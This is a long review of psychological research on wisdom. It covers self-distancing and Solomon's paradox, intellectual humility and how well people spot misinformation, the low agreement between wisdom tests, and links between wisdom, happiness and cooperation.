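*Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six publications. On average, people scored 0.32 standard deviations higher when reasoning about someone else's conflict than about their own. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person thinking about a friend's conflict does better than about 62% of people thinking about their own. The difference is real but much smaller than in the first Michigan experiment.

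The effect also varied with sample size, averaging 0.48 in samples of fewer than 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. This is worrying because small studies tend to show larger effects than large ones when journals publish striking results and disappointing ones go unpublished. Lin and colleagues did not test for this because they thought they had too few studies. The effect also depended on how researchers measured wisdom. It was 0.61 with questions like those of Grossmann and Kross, but 0.23 with the SWIS.

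The most recent evidence is weaker still. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 230 Chinese and 239 American participants to think of a real conflict, either their own or a close friend's. On the five-point SWIS, the Americans averaged 3.74 for a friend's conflict and 3.58 for their own, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. The Chinese averages were 3.97 and 3.92, too close to count as a difference. In a second study, with 189 people from each country, the gap was 0.25 points among Americans and 0.03 among Chinese participants. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people in China see close friends as part of themselves, so a friend's conflict feels less distant. But in the first study, the difference between the two countries' gaps could easily have been due to chance.

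In their third study, the researchers had some of 321 Chinese adults recall an awe-inspiring experience and the rest recall an ordinary day. Those who recalled an ordinary day showed no gap between their reasoning about friends' conflicts and about their own. A gap did appear among those who recalled awe, because they scored higher than the other group on friends' conflicts but not on their own. This is a problem for the usual explanation, which is that people reason better about others because they are less absorbed in themselves. If so, awe, the feeling of being small before something vast, should have helped people with their own conflicts too.

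Other work also casts doubt on the explanation. Grossmann and Kross linked their results to construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies of the theory failed to replicate in larger samples, which totaled 6,513 people. These failures don't refute Solomon's paradox, which rests on its own data, but they weaken its theoretical support. Wise reasoning also seems to involve more than abstract thinking. In *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete*, a study of 1,151 people, those who scored higher on wisdom used more abstract and more concrete thinking, and switched between the two.

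### From one day to the next

If people reason differently about their own problems and other people's, they may also reason differently about two problems of their own. In one study that Oakes and colleagues describe, adults in Berlin kept a diary for nine days. Each day they chose their most difficult situation, reconstructed it in detail, and answered questions about how they had reasoned. Scores from different days correlated at only 0.20. SWIS scores for two separate conflicts correlated at 0.31.

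People with a reputation for wisdom also varied from one situation to another. Glück's group interviewed Austrians nominated as wise, and a comparison group, on several days about difficult experiences. Different aspects of wisdom correlated at 0.70 within their accounts, while the correlation between interview days was 0.30.

Some of this variation must come from the measures and the events. A delayed train offers less room for compromise than a quarrel over an inheritance, so a person may score lower in a diary entry about the train without having reasoned any worse. Short daily questionnaires also have some random error. These correlations therefore overstate how much people's reasoning changes, though nobody has shown by how much.

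Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a longer study, *Wisdom Reconsidered*, which followed 499 North American adults for a year and repeatedly asked them about bad experiences. The four habits in Grossmann's definition of wise reasoning were all less stable over time than personality traits or well-being. A network model, in which the four are separate habits that influence one another, fitted the data better than a model in which a single underlying quality produces them all. Brienza and colleagues had earlier found that a model with one general factor fitted SWIS scores best, so the structure of wise reasoning remains in dispute.

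People who reported more self-distancing and more distress than usual at one point in the year also reported more wise reasoning three months later. This is better evidence than a correlation measured on a single day, because the distancing came first. It doesn't prove that distancing caused the improvement, since something else, such as starting therapy, could have caused both.

Few studies in this field follow the same people over time. Grossmann, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in their review, *Wisdom in time*, that many claims about how wisdom develops or what it leads to rest on data from a single point in time. According to nearly every theory of wisdom, people grow wiser by dealing with life's difficulties. A one-time survey can't show this, even if it finds more wisdom among people who have suffered, because they may have been wise before or may have come to describe themselves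 differently afterwards.

### Writing about oneself in the third person

The training trial tested whether people could make a habit of self-distancing. Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues had 149 people in Ontario, most of them students, keep a diary for four weeks. On days with a social event worth reporting, such as an argument or a celebration, participants wrote down their thoughts about it. One group wrote as "I", while the other used their own names, so someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks". A week before and a week after the diary, all participants came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict, with no instructions about pronouns. Coders who did not know the hypothesis scored these texts.

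Wise reasoning rose by 0.13 points on the five-point scale in the third-person group and by 0.02 in the first-person group. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but the difference between the groups' final scores was not, so the result depends on comparing people with their own starting points. Humility, perspective-taking and the search for a resolution improved, while expecting change and seeking compromise did not. The average participant did only about nine writing exercises in the four weeks.

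A second trial, of 406 American and Canadian online workers, lasted one week and added a group who kept a diary without instructions about pronouns. This time all three groups improved, by 0.31 points with the third person, 0.16 with the first and 0.13 without instructions. At the end, the third-person group scored significantly higher than either of the others, but the effect was tiny (*r* = 0.08, or less than 1% of the variance). The final test came only one day after the last diary entry, so the trial doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

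Both trials randomly assigned people to groups, so they provide better evidence of cause and effect than the diary studies. Grossmann and colleagues say the results still need independent replication and that nobody knows whether the training would help with political conflicts or financial decisions. They also warn that talking about oneself in the third person to impress others is unlikely to have the same benefit.

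### What if wisdom depends on the situation?

Oakes and colleagues conclude that wise reasoning is more like a set of strategies that people have but often fail to use than like intelligence, which is a stable ability. Grossmann includes himself among the people who fail to use these strategies. In his October 2026 essay *Wisdom is easier when it's someone else's problem*, he writes that he feels like an imposter when he tells people what he studies, because he still gets riled up and looks for ways to show that he is right.

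If this is correct, changing the circumstances in which people make decisions may be a good way to make those decisions wiser. Grossmann and Kross suggest that organisations consider whether an adviser has a personal stake in the matter before asking for advice. When the person deciding can't avoid having a stake, self-distancing might help a little. A single wisdom score would be a poor basis for choosing a judge or a mediator, since it is a weak predictor of how the person will reason on any particular day.

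Defenders of wisdom as a lasting quality can reply that low correlations between single days are to be expected, because one day, like one question on an exam, is too small a sample to judge a person by. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* measurements that correlate at *r* is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If any two days correlate at 0.20, the average of nine days has a reliability of 1.8/2.6, or 0.69, as does the average of five separate conflicts that correlate at 0.31. Berlin scores were also fairly stable when the researchers retested people within a year. In the Ontario trial, scores from the two laboratory sessions correlated at 0.48, which Grossmann and colleagues consider comparable to measures of how extraverted or conscientious someone is on a given occasion.

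This reply is good and compatible with the diary results. Some people do reason more wisely than others on average, and researchers can identify them by testing people several times. But a person's average is less useful for predicting a single important decision, especially when they have a lot at stake. Someone who reasons well about several ordinary disagreements may still reason badly about a conflict in her own marriage.

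## What is intellectual humility, and does it make people's judgements more accurate?

Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's knowledge limited. Since the 2010s many psychologists have studied it separately from the rest of wisdom, which makes it possible to ask whether this one part helps people get things right. Researchers can count how many false headlines a humble person believes, for example, whereas they can't mark advice to a fifteen-year-old as correct.

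### Admitting doubt, judging it well and acting on it

Intellectual humility is different from calibration and from willingness to revise beliefs when the evidence goes against them, though people often confuse it with both. A person can have any one of the three without the others.

Three people pick wild mushrooms. Anna says she could be wrong about any mushroom she picks, but she eats them all and hasn't changed an identification in twenty years. Ben picks only the four species he knows well. He is certain about each one and always right, so his confidence matches his accuracy, but he never allows that he might be wrong and won't look at anyone else's field guide. Clara changes her mind whenever somebody consults a book, and she is sure of each new answer.

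Researchers disagree about what the definition of intellectual humility should include. Mark Leary, a psychologist who devised one of the main questionnaires, treats admitting fallibility as the central feature. The philosopher Allan Hazlett requires a proper understanding of how well supported one's beliefs are, which is closer to calibration. Ballantyne (2021) describes a family of accounts in which humility regulates how people form opinions and respond to challenges, which might make them more sensitive to contrary evidence or less defensive. Other philosophers emphasise respect for fellow inquirers. In a review of the field, Musholt and twelve co-authors (2026) point out that even closely related features can occur without each other. For example, someone may admit to needing more evidence but never look for it, or appreciate other people's opinions without asking for help.

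### Questionnaires and tasks

Leary and colleagues published the General Intellectual Humility Scale in 2017. Respondents rate how well six statements describe them, including one about accepting that their beliefs and attitudes may be wrong. The statements cover doubt about one's own opinions and openness to changing them. Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse's Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale (2016) is longer and has four parts:

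- independence of intellect and ego, which means not feeling attacked when someone challenges one's ideas
- openness to revising one's viewpoint
- respect for others' viewpoints
- lack of intellectual overconfidence

Neither questionnaire measures calibration, because neither includes questions with right answers. Anna could honestly agree that her beliefs may be wrong, while Ben would score badly. Self-ratings of a virtue are also hard to trust, because arrogant people may sincerely believe they are humble.

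Behavioural tasks avoid some of these problems. Musholt and colleagues describe one in which children aged six to eight try to answer questions correctly and can pass any of them to someone who knows more. Another tests whether a child rechecks the evidence after a friend disagrees. Tasks for adults let them choose whether to read more about evidence against their views, or whether to withhold an answer, in effect saying "I don't know". However, a child might pass on a question out of boredom, and one afternoon's behaviour is weak evidence of a lasting trait.

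How humbly people behave may also have little to do with how humble they say they are. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, coded how humbly people behaved in discussions and gave them the Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse questionnaire. More agreeable people rated themselves as more respectful and more willing to revise their views, while older participants and men rated themselves as less willing to revise theirs. The coded behaviour was not reliably linked to age or gender and was mostly unrelated to personality.

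In *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise between the two methods. They asked 633 North Americans and 2,567 adults in 136 rural Honduran villages to recall three recent disagreements: one of their own choosing, one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. For each disagreement, participants said whether they had behaved in each of six humble ways and, if so, whether a little or very much. The simple format suited villagers with little schooling, who might have struggled with a numerical scale.

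Between 74% and 81% of the variance in humility was between the same person's different disagreements. Humility depended on whether people had been right or wrong and on the other person's status, and such differences in situation fully explained the gap between Honduran men and women. The method probably exaggerates the variation somewhat, because the researchers asked for contrasting events. Anyone who can recall being wrong has already changed their mind, and may remember being more open at the time than they were. Still, the result fits the diary studies of wise reasoning, in which the same person also varied a great deal.

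### Do humble people know what they know?

Confidence can match accuracy in two ways. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and reports 70% confidence every time. She is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which 30 answers are wrong. Another person might be too confident overall but less sure of the answers he gets wrong. Psychologists call this second skill metacognitive ability, and it is more useful for deciding when to check an answer.

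*Intellectual Humility Links to Metacognitive Ability* studied intellectual humility in 999 Americans. Participants read summaries of fictitious studies on renewable energy, chose between two interpretations of the evidence and said how confident they were. People with higher humility scores chose the correct interpretation more often. Their confidence also tracked their accuracy better, even after the researchers adjusted for their better performance. They were no less confident overall, so general self-doubt doesn't explain the result.

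However, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that humility questionnaires did not reliably predict how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, and Musholt and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the questionnaires. The conflict with more favourable findings may partly reflect different ways of scoring confidence, since simpler methods don't separate metacognitive ability from accuracy or from a general tendency to feel sure.

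*People with greater intellectual humility have superior general knowledge* (Jarrett, 2019) describes mixed results from a 2019 paper by Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues. Intellectually humbler people knew more general facts and were less likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. But they underestimated their scores on a test of cognitive ability, so in that case their modesty made them less accurate about themselves.

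### Are they better at spotting falsehoods?

The largest body of evidence concerns misinformation. *Intellectual humility and misinformation receptivity* (Bowes and Fazio, 2024) combined results from 27 papers, covering 33,814 participants. The average correlation between intellectual humility and belief in misinformation was −0.15, so humbler people tended to believe slightly less of it. If both scores follow bell curves, about 45% of the humbler half of the population would believe more misinformation than the median person, compared with 55% of the other half.

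The table gives their results for particular outcomes. The last column gives the range in which they expect 90% of the true correlations in similar new studies to fall.

| Outcome | Average correlation with humility | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.13 |
| Belief in pseudoscience | −0.20 | −0.48 to 0.08 |
| Belief in fake news | −0.12 | −0.29 to 0.06 |
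| Intention to investigate misinformation | 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.56 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.27 |
| Unwillingness to share fake news | 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.20 |
| Taking COVID-19 precautions | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.59 |

The ranges for all three kinds of belief include zero, so in some settings humbler people may believe as much misinformation as others, or slightly more. The correlation with COVID-19 precautions is the largest, but following public health advice isn't the same as judging evidence well, since someone who trusts officials without thinking would also wash their hands and keep their distance.

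The parts of the Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse questionnaire differed considerably in how strongly they were linked with disbelief in misinformation. The links were strongest for lack of overconfidence, at between −0.21 and −0.28, and only −0.04 to −0.08 for respect for others' viewpoints. Bowes and Fazio conclude that being respectful in a disagreement is worthwhile but unlikely by itself to protect anyone from false beliefs. They also caution that the studies relied on self-report and that most participants were American.

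Low belief in misinformation doesn't prove good judgement either, because a person who doubts everything will also score well. On a test with 30 true and 30 false headlines, a careful reader might accept 24 of the true ones and 6 of the false ones, while a cynic might accept 3 of each. The cynic rejects 27 false headlines and the careful reader only 24, but the cynic is just as likely to accept a false headline as a true one.

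Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, distinguishes the careful reader from the cynic. Its standard measure of discernment is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of true headlines that a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The careful reader accepts 80% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, so *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. The cynic accepts 10% of each, so *d′* is 0. Psychologists separately score response bias, a person's general willingness to say "true".

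Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, used this method with 246 people, who judged 30 true and 30 false headlines and could report or withhold each judgement. Humbler people were better at telling true headlines from false ones and at recognising which of their own answers were right. They weren't more inclined to call headlines false, so general cynicism doesn't explain the result. This makes the study stronger evidence for humility than most of the correlations in the meta-analysis, though its sample was fairly small.

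Humble people may be more discerning partly because they check more. *Intellectual Humility Predicts Scrutiny of COVID-19 Misinformation* (Koetke, Schumann and Porter, 2022) reports three studies with 1,232 participants in which humbler people were more inclined to investigate dubious claims, for instance by fact-checking them or seeking other opinions. But humility and checking could both result from something else, such as an interest in the news.

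### Arguments and political opponents

When Leary and colleagues gave people strong and weak arguments, more intellectually humble participants distinguished between them more sharply, including when the arguments opposed their initial beliefs. They were also less inclined to accuse politicians of flip-flopping for changing their positions.

The entry on intellectual humility in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science links the trait to less ideological polarisation and less political myside bias, which is judging evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. Humbler people also tend to be less hostile to those who disagree with them. They may still be convinced socialists or conservatives, since Jonah Koetke and Karina Schumann found no significant correlation between humility and the strength of people's political beliefs, as Chukwudebe, Manalili and colleagues (2025) note.

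Experiments also suggest that people can admit ignorance about a policy without changing their opinion of it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a policy they had opinions about would work. Most people can't do this well, and trying made participants realise how little they understood. In the original study, their opinions also became less extreme. In a close replication, participants again lowered their estimates of their own understanding, but their opinions did not become less extreme.

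In randomised trials, an online course called Perspectives produced small to medium increases in humility and reduced dislike between political camps. The course also taught active listening and conflict management, so the increase in humility may not have caused the drop in dislike.

Few studies test whether making people humbler makes them more accurate. Early attempts to show people the limits of their knowledge seemed to backfire by making them defensive. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Fallibility Salience Increases Intellectual Humility*, had more success in three studies with 889 people by pointing out mistakes while also letting participants affirm that it is fine to be wrong. They also found that investigating political claims made people better at telling which were accurate. Together, the findings suggest that humility improves accuracy when it leads people to check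 claims and they have something reliable to check against.

### Humility and cognitive ability

Evidence is mixed on whether humble people are more intelligent. Leor Zmigrod and colleagues found that humbler adults scored higher on tests of intelligence and of cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Judith Danovitch and colleagues found a link between humility and intelligence in children aged six to eight. But in their 2019 paper, Krumrei-Mancuso and colleagues found no relation between humility and cognitive ability, even though humbler people knew more facts. Humbler people were also more curious and more reflective. Curiosity could explain this pattern, since someone who likes learning may pick up more facts without being quicker at solving new problems.

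These results complicate the findings on misinformation. If humble people are more intelligent in some samples, intelligence may account for part of their advantage in dealing with misinformation. Because the results come from tests of humility alone, they don't settle how intelligence relates to scores on wisdom tests.

### Can people be too humble?

People who doubt their own judgement have to rely on someone else's, which may be wrong. In *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, Gollwitzer (2024) studied people who were already committed to false beliefs about vaccines or politics. According to Bowes and Fazio, humbler participants in these samples believed more in conspiracy theories. The samples' narrow range of opinion could have distorted this correlation, but we would also expect it if humble people defer to those around them who are mistaken.

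Deference can also make people abandon a correct answer. Musholt and colleagues cite research in which adults and children from cultures that value independence were less likely to go along with a consensus when they could be certain that they were right. They also report that people from more interdependent cultures, such as India, China and Japan, assessed their own knowledge more accurately. So a culture may encourage people to know their limits and also make it harder for them to disagree with a consensus when they are right.

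Humility can also slow decisions. A commander under fire or a doctor in an emergency may have to act on what they know, and dwelling on what they don't know could be more dangerous. Humility may be a burden for the person who has it, too. PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* describes research that began with surveys of 596 students and 527 other adults. People who were humble in their dealings with others had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, but those who were more aware of their own fallibility did not have fewer symptoms.

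The most serious worry is that people may doubt sound beliefs as readily as unsound ones. In *Too humble for words* (2023), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that too much humility helps misinformation spread. He cites experiments in which prompting people to be humble lowered their confidence in beliefs they had good reason to hold. For example, a man who rightly believes that smoking causes cancer might read an article disputing it, remind himself that he is no scientist, and wrongly conclude that nobody really knows.

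People can doubt themselves more selectively than this. Daniel Walters and colleagues asked people to list things they did not know before saying how confident they were in their answers to quiz questions. Confidence fell on topics where people had been overconfident and stayed about the same where it had been well calibrated. Their doubt may have been more selective because they looked for specific gaps in their knowledge. A man who asks himself exactly what he doesn't know about smoking may notice that the article gave him no new evidence, but he wouldn't learn this by telling himself that he could be wrong.

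Many philosophers would say that the man who gives up his belief about smoking isn't really humble. Dennis Whitcomb and colleagues define intellectual humility as paying appropriate attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them, which means admitting them, caring about them and taking them into account. Humility in this sense doesn't involve inventing limitations or ignoring one's strengths. Ian Church and Justin Barrett similarly place humility between arrogance, which overvalues one's own beliefs, and diffidence, which undervalues them. On both accounts, people who defer to cranks or can't decide anything have too much self-doubt rather than too much humility.

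This definition describes well what people should aim for, but it makes the effect of humility on judgement harder to test. If only appropriate doubt counts as humility, it is almost true by definition that humility improves judgement. Musholt and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say whether they are studying a virtue, which is good by definition, or a trait, which may be good or bad. They add that accuracy about oneself can't be the whole standard. A student who correctly sees how little she knows might give up studying, and patients often have to trust a surgeon whose skill they can't assess.

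People also have to judge how much doubt is appropriate in each case, which Aristotle thought required practical wisdom. If he was right, humility is part of wisdom, but people need wisdom to know how humble to be.

Megan Haggard, Whitcomb and others have published a questionnaire that treats intellectual humility as owning one's limitations. It is meant to identify the middle ground between arrogance and servility. Only two of the 54 samples in Bowes and Fazio's meta-analysis used it. Musholt and colleagues warn that people with a harmful lack of confidence can still score high on existing measures of humility.

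## Do tests of wisdom measure one thing, and does it predict good conduct?

Researchers have trouble measuring intellectual humility, which is just one part of wisdom, and they agree even less about how to measure wisdom as a whole. In *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) pooled results from dozens of studies that used eight tests. They note that scores on different tests usually correlate at 0.20 to 0.40, which means that two tests share 4% to 16% of their variance.

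Suppose a school wants a wise counsellor and shortlists the top quarter of applicants on one wisdom test. If that test correlates at 0.25 with a second one, and scores on both follow bell curves, only about 36% of the shortlisted applicants would also be in the top quarter on the second test, compared with 25% if the shortlist were chosen at random.

### Four tests of the same people

Glück and colleagues compared four established tests directly in their Austrian study. Their participants were the 47 people nominated as wise and 123 controls, most of them from a random sample of people living in the same province. For the Berlin test, participants discussed what someone could do who looks back on life and realises that they have not achieved what they wanted. The other three tests were questionnaires:

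- Monika Ardelt's has 39 items on understanding, reflection and compassion, the three qualities in her definition. Many items describe unwise attitudes, and people gain points by disagreeing with them.
- Jeffrey Webster's has 40 items on painful or morally difficult experiences, handling emotions, reminiscing, humour and openness.
- Michael Levenson's treats wisdom as self-transcendence. This means depending less on possessions, roles and other people's opinions for one's sense of self, and feeling more connected to others and to nature. One item reads "My peace of mind is not easily upset".

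Levenson's questionnaire correlated at 0.58 with Ardelt's and 0.50 with Webster's, but Ardelt's and Webster's correlated with each other at only 0.26. The Berlin test's correlations with the three questionnaires ranged from 0.23 to 0.30.

Random error lowers correlations, but not by enough to explain figures this low. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates what it would be without such error. Ardelt's questionnaire had a reliability of 0.86 and Webster's 0.90, so their correlation of 0.26 rises only to 0.26/√(0.86 × 0.90), or about 0.30.

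Glück and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for many correlations. If all the tests measured a single quality, one dimension should have dominated. Instead, the analysis produced three, which largely matched Ardelt's questionnaire, Webster's questionnaire and the Berlin test. These dimensions correlated with each other at only 0.11 to 0.17. Some parts of the tests were even negatively correlated. For example, people who said they often reminisced gained points on Webster's questionnaire but tended to score slightly lower on two of Ardelt's three qualities.

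Even a single questionnaire may not have a stable structure. *Exploring the Wisdom Structure* describes an attempt to validate Ardelt's questionnaire with 624 people in Spain. The items did not group as they had in the original version, and many belonged to more than one group, so the researchers had to create a new short form.

### Which test picked out the nominees?

The nominees scored higher on average than the controls on all four tests. The table gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages, and the share of the variance in scores that nomination explained.

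| Test | Nominees' lead | Variance explained | After adjusting for education and vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenson's questionnaire | 0.9 | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| Webster's questionnaire | 0.7 | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| Ardelt's questionnaire | 0.6 | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Berlin test | 0.5 | 6.4% | 4.6% |

The questionnaires did at least as well as the Berlin test, which takes far more work. But nominators may have chosen people who seem serene and sure of themselves, and Levenson's items measure much the same qualities. The controls were also unusual. Only about a tenth of the people invited agreed to take part, and those who did were probably more interested than most in talking about life's difficulties. Few people in either group struck the interviewers as impressively wise.

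All four tests therefore seem to pick up something that other people recognise as wisdom, even though their results barely agree. Glück and Weststrate explain this with the Indian story of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part of the animal and their descriptions differ so much that they could be of different things. Researchers may similarly have tested different parts of wisdom.

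The elephant story assumes that the tests measure parts of one thing. The low correlations fit equally well with "wisdom" being a word like "health", which covers good eyesight, a strong heart and much else. These are only weakly related to one another, but that doesn't make health an illusion. If wisdom is like this, it is still worth studying, but a single total score will mislead, and a finding about "wise people" may hold only for people who do well on one particular test.

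### Would a wise person claim to be wise?

On one of Webster's items, people report whether they have a talent for reading others' emotions. Someone who has thought hard about the times they misread a friend may hesitate, while someone who has never noticed a mistake agrees at once. This illustrates the self-report paradox, in which wise people may rate themselves lower than foolish people do because they are more aware of their limits.

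Dong and colleagues looked for signs of the paradox in correlations with socially desirable answering, the tendency to describe oneself too favourably. Some people do this to impress others, and some because they believe it. The average correlation with wisdom questionnaires was 0.15, but it varied a good deal:

- Ardelt's questionnaire: 0.27
- Levenson's questionnaire: 0.26
- Webster's questionnaire: 0.10
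- the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS): 0.01

Ardelt wrote so many items about unwise attitudes partly to stop people from flattering themselves, yet her questionnaire has the highest correlation of the four. Glück and colleagues suggest one way this precaution can fail. People gain a point by denying that things often go wrong for them through no fault of their own. A person who takes responsibility for failures will deny this, but so will someone who thinks nothing ever goes wrong for them.

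Still, a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only 7% of the variance, and some of that may not be exaggeration, since some people who say they are patient and fair really are. The evidence is weaker for the other half of the paradox, that wise people underrate themselves. If they did so heavily, the Austrian nominees should have scored low on the questionnaires, but they scored higher than the controls on all three. So the paradox probably distorts questionnaire scores without making wise people score lower than others.

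Narcissists, who have an inflated sense of their own importance, would provide a sharper test. Dong and colleagues found only four samples with measures of both narcissism and wisdom. The average correlation was 0.19 for questionnaires and −0.11 for performance measures, and neither was distinguishable from zero. They found no data on socially desirable answering in performance measures, though participants in a Berlin interview may well say what they think a thoughtful person should say.

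### Are wise people happier?

Dong and colleagues found that people with high wisdom scores are more open to new ideas and experiences, and report greater well-being. The table shows how much these correlations depend on the kind of test. "Flourishing" covers a sense of purpose and growth, good relationships and coping well with life.

| | Self-report measures | Performance measures |
|---|---|---|
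| Openness | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Flourishing | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Self-esteem | 0.33 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Agreeableness | 0.28 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress) | −0.30 | −0.05 (not significant) |

Self-reported wisdom shares about 11% of its variance with happiness. When raters judge the wisdom, the figure falls below 1%.

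Some of the difference must come from the questionnaires' content. A person who says their peace of mind is not easily upset gains a point for wisdom on Levenson's questionnaire, and will probably deny being a worrier on a personality test. Webster's questionnaire includes items on openness and has the highest correlation with openness of all the tests, at 0.45. The SWIS, which asks what people did in one conflict, has no significant correlation with self-esteem or neuroticism.

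Dong and colleagues think part of the difference is real. Performance measures test how well people can handle a hard problem, while questionnaires measure what they are usually like, which may matter more for happiness. They also checked whether the questionnaires most affected by socially desirable answering had the strongest links with personality. They found no significant pattern, but they had few studies.

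The popular claim that wise people are happier therefore rests mostly on people who describe themselves as both wise and happy. The evidence is stronger for one part of flourishing, a sense of personal growth and purpose. It correlates at 0.23 with performance measures of wisdom, which is small but hard to attribute to self-flattery. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, since people with a strong sense of purpose may think more about life's problems.

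Whether wise people have kinder values also depends on the test. *Wisdom and value orientations* compares six measures of wisdom with a survey of people's values. Ardelt's questionnaire had six significant correlations with these values and Levenson's had five, while three of the other measures had none. People who put more weight on benevolence and everyone's welfare scored higher on only two of the six measures.

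### Do wise reasoners cooperate more?

So far this evidence concerns what people say. Glück and Weststrate found surprisingly little research on how wise people deal with difficult situations in real life. The nearest thing to evidence about conduct comes from economic games, in which people decide what to do with small sums of real money.

*Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel, 2017) reported three experiments with a public goods game. Four anonymous players each receive 40 cents and decide how much to put into a common pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally among the players, regardless of what each gave. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 80 cents. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player keeps 40 cents and receives 60 more, ending up with a dollar. Each cent a player gives returns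 only half a cent to that player, so giving loses the player money even though it increases the group's total.

Earlier research had suggested that people give less when they stop to think. Grossmann and colleagues suspected that the effect depends on how people think. In their first experiment, 634 online workers played the game once. Some had to decide within ten seconds, some had to think for at least ten seconds, and the rest had no instructions about time. Participants also completed a questionnaire much like the SWIS.

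Among people who reported wise reasoning one standard deviation below average, those who had to wait gave less than those who decided quickly, though this result just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051, where *p* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). Among people one standard deviation above average, those who had to wait gave more, but the difference could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.18). The two effects differed significantly (*p* = 0.019). When people decided quickly, the wise reasoners were no more generous than anyone else. The experiment therefore suggests that wise reasoning keeps people from deciding against cooperation when they have time to think, rather than making them generous.

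In the second experiment, participants thought about their decision in either the first or the third person. In the first-person group, people who took longer gave less, but in the third-person group, the amount people gave was unrelated to how long they took. But participants chose how long to take, and slow deciders may differ from quick ones in other ways.

The third experiment was a better test, because the researchers again made some people wait. They also put a phrase at the top of the survey page, either "bird's eye view" or "here and now". Waiting had no significant direct effect on how much people gave, whichever phrase they saw. The expected pattern appeared only when the researchers looked at how long people actually took to decide. People who saw "bird's eye view" and took longer to decide mentioned moral concerns and shared interests more often when explaining their choices,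 and those who mentioned them gave more.

In the University of Waterloo's announcement of the results, Grossmann said that employers and schools may need to know how people deliberate before deciding how much time to give them for a task. The study offers limited support for this advice because it relied on single decisions about 40 cents, the effects were small to moderate, and many online workers know such games well. Cooperation is also an imperfect measure of good conduct, since people can cooperate to do harm, as in price-fixing.

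### Who seems wise in other countries?

Dong and colleagues pooled samples mostly from Europe and North America. They could not test whether culture changes wisdom's links with happiness or personality, so their averages may not hold elsewhere.

More is known about whom people in different countries regard as wise. In *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,707 people in 16 groups, including Meitei speakers in India, Zulu speakers in South Africa and university students in Peru. Participants imagined ten people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The ten included a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and the participants themselves. Each participant compared one of the ten with the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring for others'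 feelings, making up to 171 judgements. They then rated how wise each of the ten was.

The characteristics fell into two groups in all eight regions studied. One, reflective orientation, includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling emotions and drawing on experience. The other, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring about others' feelings and considering their perspectives. Reflective orientation correlated at 0.47 with ratings of wisdom, and socio-emotional awareness at 0.23.

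Participants gave the highest wisdom ratings to candidates who seemed both very reflective and very caring. But when two candidates seemed equally reflective, though not especially so, participants tended to rate the more caring one slightly less wise. For example, they considered the teacher more caring than the scientist and about as reflective, but rated the scientist wiser. In the University of Waterloo's *People seen as wise share these characteristics, according to a new study*, Rudnev explains that seeming kind and moral does not make up for seeming unable to think things through.

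Recognising that one might be wrong was part of socio-emotional awareness, which had the weaker link to perceived wisdom. Yet the experts in the survey Glück described gave their highest rating to recognising the limits of one's knowledge. A person who openly admits doubt may therefore score well on a psychologist's test without seeming especially wise to other people.

The participants' self-ratings are also relevant to the self-report paradox. They rated themselves as less reflective than most of the other candidates but more socio-emotionally aware. If people flatter themselves mainly about their warmth, questionnaires about compassion are more open to exaggeration than questionnaires about careful thought.

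The method may have increased the striking similarity between regions. Participants all worked from the same 19 characteristics, most of which came from existing theories of wisdom, so a group with a quite different idea of wisdom had little chance to express it. None of the samples was representative of its country, and Slovakia was the only European country included. Rudnev and colleagues also studied only who seems wise, and people around the world could agree about that but be wrong.

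### Nobody marks the conclusions

No standard test of wisdom checks whether a person's moral or philosophical conclusions are correct. Berlin raters and Grossmann's coders do not score the conclusion, questionnaires ask about habits, feelings and experiences, and nominators report their impressions of people. Two doctors could consider with equal care whether to help a dying patient end her life, reach opposite conclusions, and both score 6 out of 7 on the Berlin test, even though at least one of them is wrong if the question has a right answer.

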